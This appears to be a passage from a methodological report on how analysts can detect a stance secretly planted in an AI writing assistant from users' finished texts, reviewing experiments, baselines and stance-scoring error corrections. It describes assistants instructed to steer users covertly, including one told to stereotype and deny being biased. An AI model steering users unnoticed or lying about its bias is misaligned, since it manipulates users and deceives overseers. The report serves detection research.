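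Users can also accept one part of a stance and drop another. For the story about the president, the model suggested both a gender and a character, either benevolent or threatening. Writers made the president threatening in only 8 of the 162 stories where the model suggested it, and in 14 of the other 250. Yet when the model suggested a threatening woman, they wrote about benevolent female presidents significantly more often than writers without assistance did. An analyst might correctly infer from these stories that the assistant promoted female presidents but wrongly infer that it promoted benevolent ones.

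The same suggestions can also have different effects in slightly different tasks. Some detective stories began by describing the partner as trustworthy and others as untrustworthy. Suggestions of a female partner significantly reduced the number of male partners only when the partner was untrustworthy (d = 0.85, against 0.32 for trustworthy partners). Unassisted writers made the partner a man more often when the partner was untrustworthy, so there were more male partners for the suggestions to replace.

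Uptake also varied among users. Participants rated how competent their closest friends think men and women are, an indirect measure of their own beliefs. Those who rated women higher wrote more female detectives when the model suggested them. The writer's gender made no significant difference. People with only elementary English overrode the suggestions least, so their stories might be especially useful to an analyst.

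Writers can choose a character's gender in an invented story. As Baumler and Daumé point out, someone describing a real visit to the doctor is unlikely to change the doctor's gender because of a suggestion, though they might change how they describe the doctor's manner. A stance that is easy to find in fiction may therefore leave little trace in factual reports.

### Ideas discussed with a chatbot

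In *Exploring the Impact of AI Value Alignment in Collaborative Ideation* (Guo, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2024), 180 participants worked on practical problems related to economic policy, automation or workplace hierarchy. They discussed a problem with a GPT-4 chatbot, then wrote a solution of at least four sentences in a separate box, whereas autocomplete lets users insert the assistant's words with one keystroke. The researchers instructed the chatbot to support one side of the issue ("pro"), support the other ("con") or see the benefits and drawbacks of both. Each participant also solved a problem alone.

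GPT-4 then scored each solution from 0 (fully con) to 10 (fully pro). Solutions averaged 7.49 with the pro chatbot, 5.51 with the neutral one and 3.65 with the con one. Solutions that people wrote alone averaged 5.91, not significantly different from the neutral chatbot's average. The pro and con averages differed by 3.84 points, or about 1.2 standard deviations.

This is a large gap for a conversation of about ten messages, but GPT-4 both gave the advice and scored the results, using the same descriptions of the two sides. Three people rated half of the solutions on economic policy, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4's at 0.84. The researchers did not report scores for the chatbot's own messages, so we cannot calculate uptake.

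Participants had rated their own position beforehand, so the researchers could compare those who agreed with their chatbot and those who didn't. Agreement tended to make solutions more extreme, and disagreement to make them more moderate. A moderate solution could therefore come from someone who worked with a neutral chatbot or from someone with a firm opinion and an opposing chatbot.

In economic policy, the pro and con groups wrote similar solutions. Most participants already favoured equality and social programmes over free markets, and they kept leaning that way even after talking to a chatbot that favoured free markets. Only about 20 people used each version of the chatbot for each subject, so the similarity could be due to chance. But it fits the results for the stories, where a strong shared habit also hid much of the planted stance.

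Expertise may have a similar effect. One participant with 19 years of experience in the relevant field agreed with the chatbot that automating some repetitive tasks would be good, but wrote that this "wasn't my solution". Others said they relied on the chatbot because they knew little about the subject.

The planted stance showed most clearly in the solutions and the posts about social media. The gap between groups with opposed assistants was about 1.2 standard deviations in the solutions and 1.0 in the posts. It was roughly 0.5 to 0.8 for the gender of story characters, counting only stories that specified a gender, and about 0.4 for the survey answers about social media. The measures differ too much to rank the solutions against the posts. In both, people had to take a position on a question that the planted stance addressed directly, and many had no strong prior view. An analyst who can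 choose which work to collect should look for tasks like these.

### When users know about the slant

Most users don't seem to notice a planted stance. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment on social media, only 10% of the writers whose assistant shared their opinion thought its suggestions were unbalanced, as did only 30% of those whose assistant opposed their opinion. The division into these two groups is imperfect because the researchers recorded the writers' prior opinions only after the task. Guo and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly people felt the chatbot had influenced them and how far their values had shifted.

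This lack of awareness helps an analyst, because people can't deliberately edit out a slant they haven't noticed. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* found that even telling people about the assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift in their attitudes.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a different result from an experiment with 2,144 Americans. Each participant disagreed with most academic economists on some question of economic policy, and ChatGPT tried to change their mind over three rounds of conversation. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources close to the opposing political party. ChatGPT persuaded people less when they perceived it as biased. A warning that links an assistant to political opponents may have more effect than a general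 one, or people may find it easier to resist an open argument than a suggested sentence. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right. Both measured attitudes, so neither shows whether a warning would remove the slant from what people write.

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* measured how much of users' finished text came from an AI assistant. In the study, 149 people in India and the United States each wrote two short pieces, for example about a favourite food or holiday, with suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. The assistant supplied 36.4% of the characters in the group that saw no information about its values. It supplied 23.8%, about a third less, in the group that saw an overview of its values before writing and had not yet answered questions about their own.

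The other two groups answered questions about their own values first, and their reliance on the assistant did not fall significantly. Across all three groups that saw the overview, reliance fell by about 20% on average. The statistical test treated each person's two texts as independent observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

The group with the clear reduction also wrote more personal texts, about 60% of which included specific stories or details, compared with 39% in the group that saw no overview. Among everyone who saw the overview, those whose values differed more from the displayed ones relied on the assistant less, mainly because of differences on social questions.

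The reduction in accepted text could make a planted stance considerably harder to detect. If people accepted a third less, the 15-point gap between the car-ban essays would shrink to about 10 points. The gap could shrink further if they mainly rejected suggestions that expressed values they disliked. The experiment can't show whether they do, because most of the suggestions were neutral on the displayed values. It shows that some people write more of their own text after seeing such an overview, but not that they resist a slant.

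The difference between the two countries was larger than the effect of the overview. Across all groups, the assistant supplied 44% of the text for Indian participants and about 18% for Americans. To the extent that detection depends on accepted suggestions, an equally strong planted stance would probably be much easier to find in the Indian texts. An analyst who compared one assistant's Indian users with another's American users could mistake this difference in reliance for a difference between the assistants' values.

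## Choosing what to compare the planted assistant with

An analyst has to compare the users' essays with essays by similar people, and what a difference between the two sets can show depends on how the second group wrote theirs.

The comparison writers may have worked alone (the no-assistant arm), with the same assistant but no planted stance (the neutral arm), or with the same assistant and the reverse stance. As a rough guide, each group's average score is the sum of up to three parts: what the writers would have scored alone (W), the effect of using any assistant (A), and the effect of the planted stance (S). The group with the planted stance scores W + A + S.

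| Comparison group | Its average score | Planted group minus this group |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | W | A + S |
| Neutral assistant | W + A | S |
| Assistant with the opposite stance | W + A − S | 2S |

Every comparison except the one with unassisted writers removes A from the measured effect of the stance. Comparing opposite stances also doubles the signal.

The choice of baseline can change the apparent result. The brainstorming experiment by Guo and colleagues compared a "pro" chatbot, a "con" chatbot, a neutral chatbot and people working alone. With people working alone as the baseline, the "con" chatbot seems to have had more influence than the "pro" one (2.26 points against 1.58 on the ten-point scale). With the neutral chatbot as the baseline, the two had about equal influence (1.86 for "con" and 1.98 for "pro"). The neutral and solo averages did not differ significantly, so the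 imbalance in the first comparison may be due to chance.

This sum assumes, often wrongly, that the neutral assistant has no slant, that the opposite stances are equally strong, and that scores have room to rise or fall.

### What any assistant does to a text

Even an assistant with no planted stance can change the position an essay takes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and 55 to have access to GPT-4o mini, to use as they liked. The researchers then split the 55 into 27 heavy users and 28 light users, who had generated less than 40% of their text with the model, by their own account and according to the logs. Twelve of the light users had refused to use it at all.

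Another language model judged whether each essay argued for the claim, argued against it or took no side. The share that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so 30% would become about 51%. The heavy users' essays also contained about half as many pronouns and relied more on statistics and expert opinion.

An analyst who compared these essays with unassisted ones could easily report a stance that nobody had planted. Suppose unassisted essays average +0.4 on a scale from −1 (against a car ban) to +1 (for it). If an even-handed assistant made many of them noncommittal and the average fell to +0.2, the assistant would seem to oppose the ban. In a city where most people oppose the ban, the same assistant would seem to favour it.

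However, the 68.9% figure probably overstates the assistant's effect. The researchers randomized access to the model but not how heavily people used it, and someone without a firm opinion may be more likely both to let the model write and to submit an essay that takes no side. If the light users took no side about as often as the people without access, the increase across all 55 would be only about 34%. This lower figure is the right one for a randomized comparison between people with and without an assistant.

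Abdulhai and colleagues avoided this problem in a second analysis, which involved no users. They had three models revise 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021. All three models shifted the essays' meaning in much the same direction, and some shift remained when the models were told to correct only the grammar. The researchers read examples and described the direction as support for self-driving cars. A, the effect of using any assistant, can therefore include a slant of its own.

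### Three groups of career plans

Hossain and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of the two baselines because their study had both a neutral arm and a no-assistant arm. Each of their 123 students wrote a career plan of at least 200 words for a fictional recent graduate. The four graduate biographies each had a male and a female version that differed only in name and pronouns. Forty students wrote alone, 41 used a neutral assistant and 42 used a biased one. All worked in a laboratory without access to other AI tools. Those with an assistant sent it 3 to 15 messages and wrote the final text themselves.

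Both assistants were Llama 3.3 70B with different instructions. The biased instructions told the model to steer men and women towards stereotyped jobs and to deny being biased if asked. They described men as naturally driven and suited to leadership, and women as naturally warm and suited to collaborative roles. The neutral instructions told the model to avoid stereotypical jobs and to consider only the person's experiences, skills and interests.

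The researchers gave each essay an agency score, the share of its sentences that were independent and goal-directed. Their main measure was the gap in this score between essays about men and essays about women. They also counted how often the recommended occupation matched the stereotype, meaning that more than 60% of its US workers share the gender of the person in the biography. Their manipulation check covered 1,600 of the model's own essays, 400 about men and 400 about women under each set of instructions.

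| Essays by | Agency, men | Agency, women | Gap | Stereotyped occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, neutral instructions | 0.610 | 0.591 | 0.019 | 35% |
| Model, biased instructions | 0.631 | 0.288 | 0.343 | 74% |
| Students, no assistant | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 | 45% |
| Students, neutral assistant | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 | 39% |
| Students, biased assistant | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 | 71% |

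In their essays, both the biased model and the students who used it described women as much less independent and hardly changed how they described men.

Hossain and colleagues do not calculate uptake, but it follows from these figures. The numerator is how much larger the students' gap was with the biased assistant than with the neutral one, and the denominator is the same difference in the model's own essays:

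uptake = (0.242 − 0.032) / (0.343 − 0.019) = 0.210 / 0.324 ≈ 65%

If the no-assistant arm replaced the neutral arm in the numerator, uptake would be only 39%.

The 65% figure is rough. With about 20 essays in each cell, sampling error alone allows anything from about a quarter to complete uptake. The denominator also comes from full essays that the model wrote alone, which may not match the advice students received. If students asked for general career advice without mentioning the graduate, the model had no gender to stereotype. Its advice would then have been less slanted than its essays, and the students would have adopted more than 65% of the slant they saw.

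The choice of baseline also affects how certain the detection is. The following calculation uses the published averages, standard deviations and group sizes, and is not a test from the paper. The standard error of a difference between two gaps comes from the four groups of essays involved. For the biased and neutral assistants it is

√(0.093²/19 + 0.200²/23 + 0.125²/21 + 0.167²/20) ≈ 0.066

The difference of 0.210 between the biased and neutral assistants is about 3.2 times this standard error, well above the usual threshold of about 2. The difference between the biased assistant and no assistant is 0.125, with a standard error of 0.073, a ratio of only 1.7. An analyst would therefore report a stance when comparing with the neutral assistant, but could not rule out chance when comparing with no assistant.

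The paper nevertheless describes the biased group's gap as significantly larger than the other two. The supporting tests show that the gap varied across the three groups taken together, and that essays about women had lower agency scores with the biased assistant than in either other group. They do not directly compare the biased group's gap with the unassisted group's.

The comparison with unassisted students is weaker because those students produced a larger gap than students with the neutral assistant. Most of the difference comes from the essays about men, which scored 0.750 without an assistant and 0.676 with the neutral one. The neutral assistant may have reduced the students' own stereotyping, in which case A and S have opposite signs and partly cancel. But the two gaps differ by only 1.2 standard errors, so A may also be zero. Hossain and colleagues warn that their groups were large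 enough to detect only large effects and that the gap in the unassisted essays should be interpreted cautiously.

The occupations follow the same pattern. Students recommended a stereotyped occupation in 30 of 42 essays with the biased assistant, 16 of 41 with the neutral one and 18 of 40 without an assistant. The biased group differed clearly from the neutral group (p = .004). Its difference from the unassisted group (p = .024) does not meet the stricter threshold of .017 that the researchers give for three comparisons.

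Users in the neutral arm should also rely on their assistant about as much as users in the planted arm do. If the biased assistant had made students suspicious, they might have written more themselves, and the comparison would have mixed the effect of their suspicion with the effect of the stance. There is little sign that this happened. On a five-point scale, students rated the assistant's influence on their writing at 3.90 in the biased group and 4.07 in the neutral group, and nobody in either group reported unusual suggestions.

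### When the neutral assistant leans

The neutral instructions in this experiment told the model not to stereotype, so the 0.210 is the difference between a biased assistant and a deliberately corrected one. Llama without any instruction about gender might fall between the two, in which case the difference between it and the biased assistant would be smaller. Adding a group that used the unmodified model would show how much smaller.

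An assistant can also be neutral on one measure and slanted on another. In its own essays, the neutral model recommended a male-dominated occupation for 67.5% of both the men and the women. A slant that applies equally to both doesn't show up in the agency gap. In the essays students wrote with this assistant, the figures were 62% for men and 60% for women. The researchers interpret this as a male default in the model. The biographies may be partly responsible, since they mention a hackathon and a circuit prototype, which might suggest such jobs to anyone.

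This default makes the combined occupation figures misleading. The same calculation as before gives a combined uptake of 83%, but uptake for women alone was about 60%. The share of female-dominated jobs recommended for women rose from 15% to 70% in the students' essays and from 3% to 94% in the model's. For men, the biased model recommended male-dominated jobs less often than the neutral model did (54.5% against 67.5%), but students with the biased assistant recommended them more often than students with the neutral one (14 of 19 essays against 13 of 21). The difference between the students is small enough to be chance, yet it raises the combined uptake.

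Telling an assistant to respect the user's own view doesn't guarantee neutrality either. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine models draft or improve social media posts on contested topics, working from existing human texts. They told the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning, and scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after. When improving posts, Gemma 3 12B shifted the average towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where the average moved towards "against". These shifts occurred even though the researchers had excluded revisions that switched sides.

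No users took part in this experiment, and people might undo some of the changes. But a writer who asked only for better wording has little reason to look for a change of opinion. The other models showed largely similar biases, so using another company's assistant as the neutral comparison may not help.

A model's stated opinions are an unreliable way to check whether an assistant is neutral. Across models and topics, stated opinions correlated only moderately with the bias in the revisions (r = .41). The models expressed favourable opinions of atheism, for example, but tended to push users' posts against it. The experimenter therefore has to check the neutral assistant on the task that users will perform. When Tsirtsis and colleagues added ideological viewpoints to the instructions, the biases moved in predictable directions. A conservative viewpoint weakened the bias in favour of abortion,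 and a strong enough one reversed it. An experimenter might use such an instruction to correct a supposedly neutral assistant that leans to one side, though the result would need its own check.

### Liberal, conservative and neutral advice

Comparing two assistants with opposite stances can reveal a slant that comparing one of them with a neutral assistant misses. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The study had no group without an assistant, and participants didn't know that their assistant might be slanted.

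In the first task, participants gave their opinions on two fairly obscure topics before and after discussing them with the assistant. Conservatives usually support one of the topics, either covenant marriage (which makes divorce harder) or a foreign policy that disregards other countries' support. Liberals usually support the other, either the Lacey Act of 1900 (a law against wildlife and plant trafficking) or zoning that allows more apartment buildings. In the second task, participants acted as mayor and divided leftover funds among public safety, veteran services, education and welfare. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the assistant and then submitted a final one.

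The researchers put hidden text before each message, instructing the assistant to respond as a "radical right US Republican", a "radical left US Democrat" or a neutral citizen. In the opinion task, the text also specified the assistant's view of the topic. In the budget task, the conservative version favored more money for public safety and veterans, and the liberal version favored more for education and welfare. The researchers chose the wording by reading replies to sample questions on these subjects, looking for a bias that was clear but not too obvious.

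They then gave each version the Political Compass Test, a 62-item questionnaire that places answers on an economic and a social scale. The liberal and conservative versions scored on the intended sides. The neutral one scored near the centre and refused to take a position on 76% of the items, compared with 6% for the conservative version and none for the liberal one. This is a weak check on the neutral version, because a model can decline to state an opinion on a law and still describe it in a way that makes people support it.

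The table shows how far each slanted assistant moved opinions compared with the neutral one. The figures are coefficients from an ordinal logistic regression. Positive numbers mean a more conservative shift, and an asterisk marks significance at the 5% level. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the third column minus the second.

| Topic and participants | Liberal minus neutral | Conservative minus neutral | Conservative minus liberal |
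|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative topic, Democrats | −0.85* | 0.98* | 1.83 |
| Conservative topic, Republicans | −0.79* | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| Liberal topic, Democrats | 0.01 | 1.44* | 1.43 |
| Liberal topic, Republicans | 0.20 | 1.42* | 1.22 |

The planted stance had a significant effect relative to the neutral arm in five of the eight cases. The liberal assistant made no detectable difference on the liberal topics for either party, and the conservative assistant made none for Republicans on the conservative topics.

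The liberal stance did not show on the liberal topics because the neutral assistant had also moved both Democrats and Republicans in the liberal direction. An analyst who compared only the users of these two assistants would find no stance on those topics, even though one assistant was instructed to be radically liberal.

The neutral assistant's effect has several possible explanations. Fisher and colleagues suggest that people lack party cues on obscure issues, so a conservative who learns that the Lacey Act includes criminal penalties may come to like it. About 81% of participants began by asking what the topic was, and a plain description of a law against wildlife trafficking might win support from any source. The questionnaire may also have contributed, since participants could answer "I don't know enough to say" before the conversation but had to choose a side afterwards. Or the neutral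 assistant may have leaned left. A group that read an encyclopedia entry instead of talking to the assistant would have helped separate the effect of basic information from the effect of the assistant. A no-assistant arm is useful for this, though it is a poor baseline for the stance itself.

The budget conversations offer a little evidence that the neutral assistant leaned liberal. The researchers had GPT-4 label how the assistants framed their advice, for example in terms of fairness or security. The neutral assistant's framing differed much more from the conservative one's (χ² = 52.07) than from the liberal one's (χ² = 16.92), although the two slanted groups were almost the same size. But this was a different task, in which people did respond to the liberal assistant.

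### Running out of room

Fisher and colleagues attribute all three missing effects on opinions to ceiling effects, meaning that scores were already so close to one end of their range that a further push couldn't move them much. A floor effect is the same problem at the other end, as with the rare female presidents in the phone stories.

This explanation is more credible for the liberal topics because the conservative assistant moved both parties considerably on the same questions, which shows that the scale could register a change and that people were willing to change their minds. The explanation is weaker for Republicans on the conservative topics. If they didn't respond because they already agreed, those who had never known about the topic should have had more room to change their views. Yet the conservative assistant had no significant effect on them either, and the estimate was slightly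 in the liberal direction (−0.18). That group was small, however, and some of its members may have come to agree as soon as the neutral assistant explained the topic.

Comparing the two slanted assistants with each other reduces the problem, because scores that can't rise can usually still fall. All four differences in the last column have the expected sign. The standard errors for the comparisons with the neutral assistant are between 0.33 and 0.38. If the standard errors for the direct comparisons are similar, as the group sizes suggest, all four differences exceed 2.5 standard errors. An analyst could therefore detect a difference for every type of topic and both parties, including the three cases where the comparison with the neutral assistant failed.

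A difference between two slanted assistants doesn't show which one caused it. On the liberal topics, the gap between the conservative and neutral assistants accounts for nearly all of the gap between the slanted ones. Without the neutral assistant, an analyst would get the same result if one assistant were strongly conservative and the other had no stance.

### Comparing people with their own first draft

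The planted stances were easier to find in budgets than in survey answers, and budgets are closer to the finished work an outside analyst might obtain. The researchers compared each of the two stances with the neutral arm on four budget lines for each of two parties. Twelve of the 16 comparisons were significant at the 5% level.

The four exceptions all involved an assistant whose stance opposed the participant's party. The conservative assistant had no significant effect on Democrats' spending on public safety or welfare, and the liberal one had none on Republicans' spending on veterans or welfare. Yet people changed their budgets most in these pairings. After talking to the conservative assistant, Democrats raised spending on public safety by an average of 3.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 5.2) and cut welfare by 2.7 (0.8 to 4.7).

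The two results are compatible because they use different baselines. People make their first budget without assistance, so the change from first to final budget includes the effect of getting any advice at all and having time to reconsider. Subtracting the change in the neutral arm removes that effect but adds the random variation of a second group. Either could explain why the change from the first budget was clear but the difference from the neutral arm was not.

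Scoring the four budget lines separately also splits the assistant's effect between scores. The conservative assistant favoured two of the lines, and Democrats who used it moved a total of 8.5 points into them. Republicans who used the liberal assistant moved 8.4 points into education and welfare. A single score for each pair would match the planted stance better, but an analyst who doesn't know the stance wouldn't know which lines to combine. An outsider would also usually have only the final budgets, and would have to find these shifts among people whose priorities already differed.

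### Which comparison to use

The neutral arm best protects specificity. If the baseline is unassisted writing, any change an ordinary assistant makes to a text can cause a false alarm, including the shift toward noncommittal essays that Abdulhai and colleagues found. An experimenter can instead give two separate groups the same neutral assistant and show the analyst both sets of writing. Any stance the analyst reports from the difference between them is then a false alarm.

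This remains true even if the neutral assistant leans, because both groups receive the same leaning. But a shared leaning makes the neutral arm a poor baseline for measuring sensitivity, as the liberal topics showed. Comparing assistants with opposite stances is more useful for that. If the stances are equally strong and neither reaches a ceiling, the difference between them is twice the difference from a neutral arm, with about the same random variation. This comparison also tests whether the analyst gets the direction right, since calling every assistant liberal would be wrong half the time.

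A good test would therefore include both opposite stances and a neutral arm, plus a no-assistant arm if the budget allows. The unassisted work shows where the writers started and how close they were to a ceiling. It can also partly replace a missing neutral arm. Jakesch and colleagues had no neutral assistant, but their two opposed assistants moved posts about equally far from the unassisted average in opposite directions, which suggests that A was near zero for that task. With only one planted stance, they could not have separated the effect of the stance from that of using an assistant.

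## Scoring stance in finished work

To compare two groups of essays, an analyst first has to turn each essay into a number. In the car-ban example, that number is the share of sentences in favour of the ban, so every sentence needs a label. People, a trained classifier or a language model can assign the labels. Other tasks, such as dividing a budget, produce a number directly.

### Human labels

A human rater reads a sentence, usually with some of the surrounding text, and labels it "for", "against" or "neutral" according to written definitions. Jakesch and colleagues scored the posts about social media in their study this way. The main difficulty is that raters disagree. For example, one rater could read "The ban would completely change the city centre" as a promise and another could read it as a warning.

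How much raters disagree depends on the material. Two annotators agreed on 86% of 150 news sentences in *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), which covers the war between Russia and Ukraine. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students labelled 40 statements as opposing, neutral or supporting, and all four agreed on only 37.5% of them. Averaging over many sentences removes most random disagreement, but not a mistake that most raters share.

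Raters shouldn't know which assistant a writer used, but even then the style of a text can affect their ratings. Readers in the study by Röttger and colleagues didn't know which paragraphs involved AI, but they rated the writers' opinions as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when AI had helped. Ratings of extremity also rose with ratings of confidence (r = 0.60) and clarity (r = 0.52). AI may have made the opinions in the text more extreme, or readers may have mistaken confident prose for extreme opinions.

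An even-handed assistant can appear to have a planted stance if it makes essays seem more extreme. Suppose 70% of writers favour a car ban, 30% oppose it, and the assistant makes every essay seem 4.5 points further from the middle of the scale. The average score then moves 0.7 × 4.5 − 0.3 × 4.5 = 1.8 points towards favouring the ban.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from texts that people have already labelled, then assigns labels to new texts, often with a confidence score. It takes little compute to run on thousands of essays, but it can fail on text unlike its training examples. *Disagreement is Disappearing on U.S. Cable Debate Shows* (2025) reports that a conventional classifier trained to detect agreement and disagreement between speakers was right only 55% of the time. Adding an existing dataset to the training examples lowered its accuracy to 48.5%.

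A classifier also can't return a category it never learned. Tsirtsis and colleagues built classifiers that place a text on a scale between "against" and "in favour", and found them inadequate for a set of texts that contained many neutral claims. Assisted writing may also be neutral. In the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, heavy users more often wrote essays that took no side. A two-way classifier has to assign such essays to one side or the other, and if it puts most of them on the same side, an assistant that only makes people noncommittal will seem to have a stance.

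### Language-model judges

A language model can label text from written instructions, with or without examples, so the analyst doesn't have to train a classifier. *Whose Side Are You On?* used GPT-4o mini to label Reddit comments on the Israel-Gaza war as pro-Israel, pro-Palestinian or undefined. (A different paper with the same name covers Gemma's political stance.) On a test set of 1,057 comments, the model matched the human labels 83.6% of the time with a basic prompt and 87.0% with one engineered for the task. It chose "undefined" slightly too often.

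Accuracy was lower on some other material. In the corpus of war news, the model phi-4 agreed with a human annotator on 73% of sentences, while the two human annotators agreed with each other on 86%. On the cable debates, GPT-4 was right 73% of the time without training for the task. Fine-tuning raised accuracy to 84% for GPT-4o and 89% for a much smaller DeepSeek model. These are all older or small models, and a current one may do better.

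A judge can also be about as good as an individual rater even when the raters disagree a lot. *Beyond Polarization* compared each of its four raters, and a language model, with the consensus of the other three raters. The model was at least as close to the consensus as the rater was in 150 of 160 comparisons. The 150 includes ties, which are common on a three-point scale.

Overall accuracy can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a dataset in which 89% of the texts had the highest consistency score. A judge that gave every text this score would be 89% accurate without detecting any difference between them. An analyst therefore needs to measure the judge's accuracy separately on sentences that favour the ban and sentences that don't.

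### Outcomes that need no reading

The budgets in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues were already numbers, so no rater or classifier could mislabel them, but they are hard to interpret. A larger share for public safety might reflect a conservative assistant, a recent burglary in the participant's street or advice to spread the money more evenly. The analyst also needs a task in which the planted stance would affect the numbers, and many stances don't correspond to an obvious budget item.

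AI assistance alone can also change a measurement. Röttger and colleagues gave readers 20 pence and let them pass any part of it to the writer of a paragraph. Readers were told that the writer would receive triple what they passed on and could return some of it. They passed on an average of 1.56 pence more when the paragraph was AI-assisted, although none of the models had a planted stance. The study measured the choices of readers rather than of people using an assistant, but it shows that a measure can avoid labelling error and still be affected by something other than stance.

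### How labelling errors shrink a difference

For a label with two values, such as "in favour" and "not in favour", two error rates determine how mislabelling affects the scores. In this section, sensitivity is the probability that a sentence in favour is labelled "in favour", and specificity is the probability that any other sentence is labelled "not in favour". Both terms describe single labels, whereas for indirect detection they describe whole trials.

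The sentences labelled "in favour" include those that really are in favour and that the scorer caught, plus the others that it mislabelled:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives the form in which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, present it:

observed share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true share + (1 − specificity)

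If both groups have the same error rates, the last term is the same for both and disappears when the analyst subtracts one group's share from the other's:

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

Suppose 40% of the sentences in one group of essays and 60% in the other really favour the ban, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The observed shares are

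0.9 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 48%

0.9 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 62%

The classifier shrinks the true difference of 20 points to 14, because it multiplies the difference by 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. Both measured shares are too high because the classifier pulls every share towards 67%, where its two kinds of error cancel. An analyst who looked only at the first group would think opinion was almost evenly divided.

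A scorer that is right 87% of the time on each kind of sentence would shrink the measured difference by about a quarter, and one that is right 73% of the time would shrink it by more than half. Scoring more essays would make the smaller difference easier to distinguish from chance, but would not correct its size.

If the scorer does better than chance and its error rates are the same in both groups, labelling errors make stances harder to detect but don't change the direction of the expected difference between the groups. Two groups with the same true share still get the same expected score.

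### Errors that differ between groups

The more serious problem arises when the scorer makes different mistakes on the two groups. Suppose that 40% of the sentences in both groups favour the ban. The first group wrote alone, and the classifier has the same error rates as before. The second group used an assistant whose polished, upbeat sentences the classifier more often mistakes for support, so its specificity on their essays is only 0.7. The observed shares are now

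0.9 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 48%

0.9 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 54%

The assistant seems to favour the ban by six points, although it had no effect on the share of sentences that favour the ban. Collecting more essays makes this false difference more statistically significant. If sentences are treated as independent, the difference is 1.9 times its standard error with 500 sentences in each group, just short of the usual threshold for significance, and six times its standard error with 5,000.

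A real effect can also appear reversed if the classifier's error rates differ between assisted and unassisted essays. Suppose the assistant raises the true share of essays favouring the ban from 40% to 50%, but the classifier's sensitivity falls to 0.7 on the assisted essays while its specificity stays at 0.8. The classifier then labels 45% of the assisted essays as favouring the ban, compared with 48% of the unassisted ones, so an assistant that favours the ban seems to oppose it.

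In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how much a judge's errors can depend on who wrote the text. Two language models judged whether Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B had answered exam questions correctly. The table shows sensitivity + specificity − 1, the factor by which labelling error shrinks a difference.

| Subject and judge | Gemma 3's answers | Qwen 2.5's answers |
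|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Both judges were much worse at judging Gemma's biology answers than Qwen's. In mathematics, the confidence intervals for the differences include zero. A judge can therefore have similar error rates for two sources on one subject and very different rates on another. These numbers don't predict the errors in a study of stance, because judging an exam answer is a different task from labelling an opinion.

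Comparing a planted assistant with a neutral or opposite one also helps with scoring errors. If all the essays contain text from the same model, a scorer is more likely to make the same mistakes in every group. The planted stance can still change the wording, so the analyst needs to check whether the mistakes differ between groups.

### Correcting the scores by hand

To correct the scores, the analyst has people label a random sample of sentences from each group, and uses these labels to estimate the scorer's sensitivity and specificity in that group. Turning the earlier formula around then gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a correction that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

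corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example with the false six-point difference, the corrected share is 40% for both the unassisted essays (0.28 / 0.7) and the assisted essays (0.24 / 0.6), so the correction removes the false stance.

The false difference remains if the analyst saves money by hand-labelling only the unassisted essays and using their error rates for both groups. The corrected share for the assisted essays is then 0.34 / 0.7 = 49%. The false difference has grown from six points to almost nine because the correction divides it by 0.7, as it would a real difference. In Fiedler's biology comparison, applying the error rates from one model's answers to both models reversed the direction of the result, and the confidence interval excluded the true value.

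Another correction, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the machine's labels to make the estimate more precise. In its simplest form, the analyst subtracts the human share from the machine's share in the hand-labelled sample, then subtracts that difference from the machine's share for the whole group. If people label 41% of the sampled sentences "in favour" and the machine labels 55% that way, the machine is 14 points too high, so its share of 54% for the whole group is corrected to 40%. A refined version, PPI++, gives the machine's labels less weight when they are less informative.

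The following calculation compares these methods on the same example. It assumes that sentences are independent, that each group has 200 randomly chosen sentences labelled by hand, and that there are enough machine labels to make their sampling error negligible.

| Method | 95% margin of error for the difference |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±11.8 points |
| Human labels alone | ±9.6 points |
| PPI++ | ±7.4 points |

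The Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise here than using the human labels alone, because 200 labels only roughly determine the classifier's error rates. Lee and colleagues identify when the corrected scores are more precise than human labels alone, which depends on the true share and the classifier's accuracy. With 400 hand labels in total, even PPI++ cannot reliably detect a real difference of six points.

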